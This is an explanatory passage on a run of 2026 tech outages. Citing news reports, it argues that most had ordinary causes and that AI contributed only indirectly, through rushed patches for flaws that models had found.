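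*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) likewise reported that officials denied any attack. A government has reasons to calm the public, but the failures appeared to have ordinary causes, such as routine updates and security fixes.

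Past experience also favours an ordinary explanation. Whittaker (2026), who has covered security for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that when people ask whether a big outage was a cyberattack, the answer is almost always no. He blames outages on years of underinvestment in old systems. People also notice small failures more after several large ones in the same week.

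AI played an indirect part. Models are finding so many flaws that organisations are rushing to install fixes, and a rushed fix can break the system it was meant to protect. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. Some of the disruption therefore came from defending against AI-assisted attacks, though people experienced it much as they would an attack.

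One real cyberattack occurred in the same period, on an unclassified CIA system. Even that attack is evidence about AI only if investigators find that the attackers used a model to do something they couldn't have done without it.
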